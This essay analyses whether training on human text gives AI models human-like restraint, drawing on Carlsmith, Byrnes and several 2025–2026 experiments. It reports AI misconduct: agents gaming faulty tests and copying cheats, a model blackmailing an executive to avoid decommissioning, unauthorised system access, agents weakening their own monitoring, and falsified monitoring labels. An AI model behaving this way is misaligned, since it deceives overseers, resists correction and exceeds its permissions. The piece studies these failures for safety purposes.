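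Carlsmith compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a strange concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the honest AI is safe, the schmonest one may be safe too, provided that the two concepts still agree when the AI has a chance to seize power. People's concepts of honesty also differ, though less. Two people may disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be honest, but we can still trust both of them with the accounts.

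The argument depends on how the AI uses the concept. Image classifiers recognize cats in an alien way, and specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, but they identify most new photographs correctly. Using a classifier to find the most catlike image possible would be a much harsher test, since small errors in its concept of a cat could then determine the whole picture. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting dishonest plans is more like recognizing cats. An honest person rules out the dishonest options and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest thing to do.

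He admits that strangeness has a cost. If we knew that an AI understood honesty exactly as we do, we could predict what it would do in a new situation. With schmonesty we have to rely on its past behavior, and we need far more confidence in an AI that might destroy the world than in software that sorts photographs. (By "human-like", he means built out of human concepts, not shared with actual humans. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have human-like motives in this sense if it meant by "paperclip" what we do.)

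Pessimists reply that a planner will find the nearest route to its goal that its rules do not forbid. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one in every thousand dishonest ways of seizing power. If an AI happens to come across a single such plan, the chance that its rule fails to stop it is 0.1%. But if it searches through 10,000 of them for one that is permitted, and the errors are independent, the chance that it finds at least one is

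1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 99.995%

The search now selects for exactly the errors that hardly mattered when plans turned up by chance. This is the weak point in the comparison with cats, because a photograph doesn't search for a way to fool the classifier.

But the reply doesn't depend on the rule being strange. An AI with a flawless human concept of honesty could look for an honest way to take over the world. Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies to an AI that perfectly satisfies human ideals of virtue, if it has an ambitious goal and enough ways to pursue it. If the pessimists are right about this, replacing strange motives with human ones would not make the AI safe, and the counter-charge is aimed at the wrong defect.

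Part of Carlsmith's answer is to limit what an AI can do as well as shape what it wants. Developers could also try to rule out power-seeking in general instead of listing forbidden acts, and could use other AIs to look for gaps. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it if it stands to gain enough. But Carlsmith doesn't favor absolute prohibitions, because an AI that would do anything to avoid the slightest risk of breaking a rule would be useless. These measures are more plausible for AIs that people can still partly contain than for one that can think of far more options than its overseers can.

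Carlsmith also mentions a broader worry that advanced minds may strongly tend to want to do their own thing rather than take orders. He treats this as a restatement of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require the AI to resent anything. But the wording sounds like a human servant's resentment, and a pessimist who relied on it would be open to the original charge of anthropomorphism.

Training remains a problem for his proposal. His comparison of honesty and schmonesty assumes that neither AI is pretending. But developers who reward an AI for turning down power when they are watching are in the same position as the robot's owner, and may get an AI that turns down power only when watched. Byrnes thinks human brains avoid this because their reward function can respond to a plan before anyone acts on it. If so, a machine may need training that responds to its reasoning as well as its conduct,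 but that reasoning need not include a wish to be liked.

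## Does training on human text justify expecting human restraint?

Yudkowsky named anthropomorphic optimism in 2008, about ten years before the first large language models. He had in mind machines that would share no history with people, so the only basis for expecting one to be considerate was the example of considerate people. Language models do share some history with us, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. This gives us a reason, though possibly a weak one, to expect them to resemble people in certain ways, so expecting it is not anthropomorphizing.

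### What a model can learn from text

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. This is imitative learning, since a system that can predict what a person would write next can also write it. During *post-training*, developers turn the model into a useful assistant by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding its own good answers through reinforcement learning.

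Pretraining gives the comparison with people a causal basis. People often keep promises when they could profit by breaking them, and they write a great deal about why. To predict such writing well, a model has to reproduce the pattern, whether or not it feels anything. Soares argues that human kindness arose from the particular circumstances in which our ancestors reproduced, but a model could acquire the pattern from human writing without sharing that history. Bostrom similarly allowed that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, although writing records much less of a person than a brain does. Anthropic has proposed the "persona selection model" to explain why modern training tends to create human-like AIs.

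But a model that imitates human writing doesn't necessarily imitate a decent person, because it also learns from the words of swindlers and tyrants. Suppose 1% of the people it imitates have no conscience. A real person mostly either has a conscience or lacks one, but a model that copied the whole mixture faithfully would act without one in about 1 conversation in 100, or 10,000 in a million. An optimist therefore has to rely on post-training to select a good character from the many the model could play, and to keep the model in that character.

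Carlsmith gives a reason to think post-training can do this. Pretraining gives a model human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape its motives, for example by rewarding honest answers. By contrast, natural selection couldn't make our ancestors care directly about spreading their genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. Carlsmith accepts that a model could have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it, and claims only that the concept is more likely to end up among its motives if the model has it early. That seems right, though it doesn't tell us how much more likely.

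### Counting good behavior as evidence

Carlsmith also complains that many people who worry about AI count evidence in only one direction. They treated Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023, as a sign that good behavior is hard to train, but did not treat the scarcity of similar cases since then as a sign that it is easy. He argues that anyone who learns from the bad cases should learn from the good ones too.

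Probability theory supports him. Suppose each new model has a 40% chance of a Sydney-like episode if alignment is hard, and a 20% chance if it is easy. An episode doubles the odds that alignment is hard, and a release without one multiplies them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After one episode and three releases without one, the odds are 2 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.84 times what they were, though someone who counted only the episode would think they had doubled.

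But the good cases don't have to count for as much as the bad ones. If the chance that a release has an episode of bad behavior is 10% when alignment is hard and 1% when it is easy, one episode multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by ten, and it takes about 24 releases without one to cancel that. Good behavior is also no evidence against a danger that would produce the same behavior, such as an AI that would be polite while waiting for a chance to seize power. So a pessimist may discount some of the good cases, but only by explaining why the pessimistic theory predicted them.

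Carlsmith also observes that when models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for purposes a person can recognize, such as finishing a task or staying helpful. He had not seen a model go rogue in pursuit of a strange long-range goal, though he warned that this could change fast, and he found some published samples of models' reasoning creepy and alien. He wrote this shortly before he took a job at Anthropic. His observation counts against the idea that models' motives are already alien, but it is less reassuring about safety, since many people have done great harm for recognizable reasons.

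Some people who are very worried about AI acknowledge that current models often behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", though he worries about future systems. Asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want on ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he thought it would be close and that he would probably pick the model.

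### Byrnes's disjunction

Byrnes is pessimistic about superintelligence, but in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he agrees that an AI that learns by imitating people is not ruthless by default, because the people it imitates are not ruthless. He thinks today's language models get almost all their abilities from pretraining, and he doesn't expect them to kill everyone.

His fear concerns the other way to do impressive things, which is to search for whatever actions achieve a goal. He argues that search turns mild aims into ruthless ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, which might mean drugging them. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He then sets out two possible futures:

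- Language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation. They never get far beyond what humans have written, and superintelligence eventually comes from a different kind of AI that relies on search.
- Somebody finds a way to take language models far beyond human writing. Byrnes thinks the only way to do this is to give them the full power of search.

Either way, he concludes, superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He expects the first future.

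In the comments, Byrnes explains what he means by getting far beyond human writing. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in that position invented language, science and industry, but Byrnes thinks today's models could not do anything comparable. If improved models could, some process would have to select which of their new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection would have to be goal-directed, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

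A commenter objected that humans invented things without becoming ruthless, because they kept their social instincts while they planned, so a model that imitated how people invent might also imitate their restraint. Byrnes replied with the example of a student, Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he was before or after that month, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to a subject that nobody has yet invented.

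A recent mathematical proof is some evidence against that answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A system that could only produce what a skilled human would have written next is unlikely to have found it.

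Byrnes can reply that even a brilliant proof is one step beyond existing mathematics, whereas the box requires thousands of years of steps. He could also say that his second future has begun. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the new results may come from search. The commenter also objected that this trend should make Byrnes less sure that models' abilities come almost entirely from pretraining. But if models have started to rely on search, then on his theory they should also be getting more ruthless.

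A toy model of training suggests when that would happen. Suppose a model starts out solving 99% of its problems honestly and cheating on 1%, because that is roughly what people do. Each round of training then reweights the two methods in proportion to how often they earn the reward. If cheating always earns the reward and honesty earns it half the time, the odds of cheating double every round. After seven rounds they have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, so the model cheats more often than not. If it had started by cheating once in a million problems, this would have taken 20 rounds. But if cheating earns the reward no more often than honesty does, the odds never rise.

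On this view, reinforcement weakens human restraint wherever ruthlessness earns more reward, and imitation only delays this. The disjunction overlooks that reinforcement can also leave restraint intact where ruthlessness earns no more reward. New mathematics is therefore a poor test of Byrnes's prediction, because a proof checker doesn't reward false proofs and a ruthless search for a valid proof harms nobody. Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess and design chips. We learn more from situations in which a model could gain by being selfish or cheating.

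### Models in economic games

Economists have long used simple games to create such situations for people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play a *public goods game* for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. When all seven share one pool, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 (1.6/7) to the player who gave it. Players could also join a group in which members spent tokens to reward or punish one another.

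People contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the human experiment that this one copied. Four ordinary language models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave at most a quarter of its tokens 69% of the time.

This looks like what Byrnes would predict, but some details don't fit neatly. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more on average when run at higher effort, rising from 9.3 tokens at the lowest of three levels to 12.6 at the highest. The ordinary models' generosity was close to the human level, but they sustained cooperation differently. They mostly rewarded, while the humans punished more often than they rewarded.

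*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1. Explicit reasoning reduced both cooperation and the punishment of selfish players, and groups that included o1 earned less in total. The title refers to a finding that humans are also greedier when they calculate than when they act on impulse. So a model that becomes selfish when it reasons may be displaying a human trait or losing one. A much larger experiment has since tested newer models.

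*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5%. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot games, but the comparison is imperfect because the models played repeatedly.

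All 25 models learned from human text, but their cooperation rates varied widely, whereas their rates were close together in games that tested coordination and strategic skill. The best predictor of cooperation was which company had made the model, but even within a company it changed over time. It fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across several generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's. (GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, cooperated 48.4% of the time.) Affonso attributes these differences to the companies' training. Evidently, a model trained on human text can be cooperative but won't necessarily be.

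The last round is the most informative, because nobody can retaliate afterwards and defecting always earns more points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through the ninth, but never cooperated in the tenth. Even an AI that cared about nobody could show this enforced kind of restraint. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds. Claude models have also had plenty of reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't always destroy cooperation. But people cooperate in only 10–20% of last rounds, so Claude wasn't just doing what people do. Affonso also allows that Claude may just not have been inclined to work out that defecting was safe.

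These games provide evidence about cooperation, a little about contentment because some involved bargaining, and hardly any about modesty. The models that cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma did not consistently demand a smaller share when they bargained, and Affonso treats the two dispositions as independent. A proper test of contentment would be to offer a model far more than its task required and record whether the model took it.

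### Cheating and persistence

A model has little tendency to pursue points in a game unless it has been trained to, but developers do reward coding models for passing tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to fool the test could pass it. The instructions forbade writing such code. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Vaid tested 20,111 agents across 17 experiments.

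Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When lone agents read a single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection against copying. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat copied it, nearly always even though they could see it had been rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut the share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

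Vaid compares this to human behavior. People are more willing to break a rule when they see others break it with approval, and a model that learned from people may have learned this from them. A simpler explanation is that a teammate's cheat shows an agent how to pass a test it couldn't otherwise pass. Vaid thinks this may be part of the answer, since most agents copied even a cheat labeled as rejected. But it can't be the whole answer, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when the code stayed the same and one added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

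If Vaid is right about the comparison, an AI that imitates humans can pick up their weaknesses as well as their restraint. Slave-owners showed little restraint when their neighbors also owned slaves, and an AI that takes its standards from other AIs could be influenced just as easily.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. So the result shows that a capable model can resist this pressure, but it isn't enough to rank the companies.

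An experiment at Google DeepMind also produced both kinds of behavior. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Byrnes thinks human institutions survive because most people enforce norms as well as follow them. Some of these agents did enforce a norm, whatever their reason.

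Evidence also comes from incidents outside experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. It blamed the incidents partly on its own poor security, and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring of them. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

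Motivated reasoning is a very human failing, but Yudkowsky also predicted that training on harder and harder problems would produce excessive persistence. Either way, these incidents count against expecting cooperation, in the sense of regard for other people, whenever a task gets difficult. Like the Hugging Face break-in, they are weaker evidence about modesty and contentment, since the agents may have wanted nothing beyond the task. The agent that weakened its own overseers comes closest to a failure of modesty, because doing so left it with more control, whatever its reason.

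### Can developers train restraint that carries over?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a failure of modesty from older Claude models. In one of their tests, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the decommissioning. Across this and two similar tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

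The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations, helped little and reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons. The most efficient training taught the model to give thoughtful advice to *users* who faced ethical dilemmas. It included no situations like those in the test, yet it cut the model's own misbehavior to about zero with a small fraction of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit than models trained on near-copies of the test.

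Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from the human text the model was trained on. Where safety training left a gap, the model seems to have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. Much science fiction is about AIs that turn on people. To counteract this influence, the researchers wrote documents describing the character they wanted Claude to have and stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

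A model trained on human writing can learn how people expect an AI to behave as well as how people themselves behave, which complicates the argument from imitation. Those expectations are often grim. An optimist who expects the model to act like an ordinary person may be right about its manners but wrong about what it does when someone threatens to switch it off.

The improvements persisted through further reinforcement learning, which is encouraging. But that training rewarded harmless behavior, so it didn't test Byrnes's worry about training that rewards results. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training encouraged cheating.

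Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often carries over poorly and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His judgement is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that one kind of training carried over and another did not. But because his judgement is more recent and more general, their result is better evidence that ethical training can carry over than that it usually does. In July 2026, Anthropic also published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI.

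### A character or a role?

A model that behaves well may have acquired something like human restraint, or it may have learned to play a restrained character. Several results suggest that the character matters a great deal. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Models they trained on documents about Claude's values also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both the same training in good behavior. The two models could end up with different values.

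Vaid found something similar with bad behavior. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Most of the effect therefore disappeared outside the original conversation.

People change with their surroundings too, but if Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, an instinct makes them care about living up to the people they admire. None of these experiments can show whether a model has anything comparable. When Claude cooperates in the last round of a game, we can rule out fear of retaliation in that game, but it may be playing a fair-minded character because the situation resembles one in which such a character would appear. It may also have been playing a character when it made its 84 reports of the faulty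 test.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether an AI is restrained or only plays a restrained role. A bank doesn't care whether its cashier is honest at heart, as long as he always acts honestly. The difference matters in situations unlike any in training, where the AI may stop playing the role because nothing prompts it to. A real opportunity to take over the world would be such a situation, and developers can only simulate it.

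Researchers could learn more by studying how a model reasons as well as what it does, as Affonso and Vaid both did using models' written reasoning. But Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Lindsey's team now puts more effort into examining what happens inside models.

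The good behavior of current models is also less reassuring if they could have achieved little by behaving badly. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If such a model tried to seize power, it would almost certainly fail, so even one that cared about nobody would have good reason not to try.
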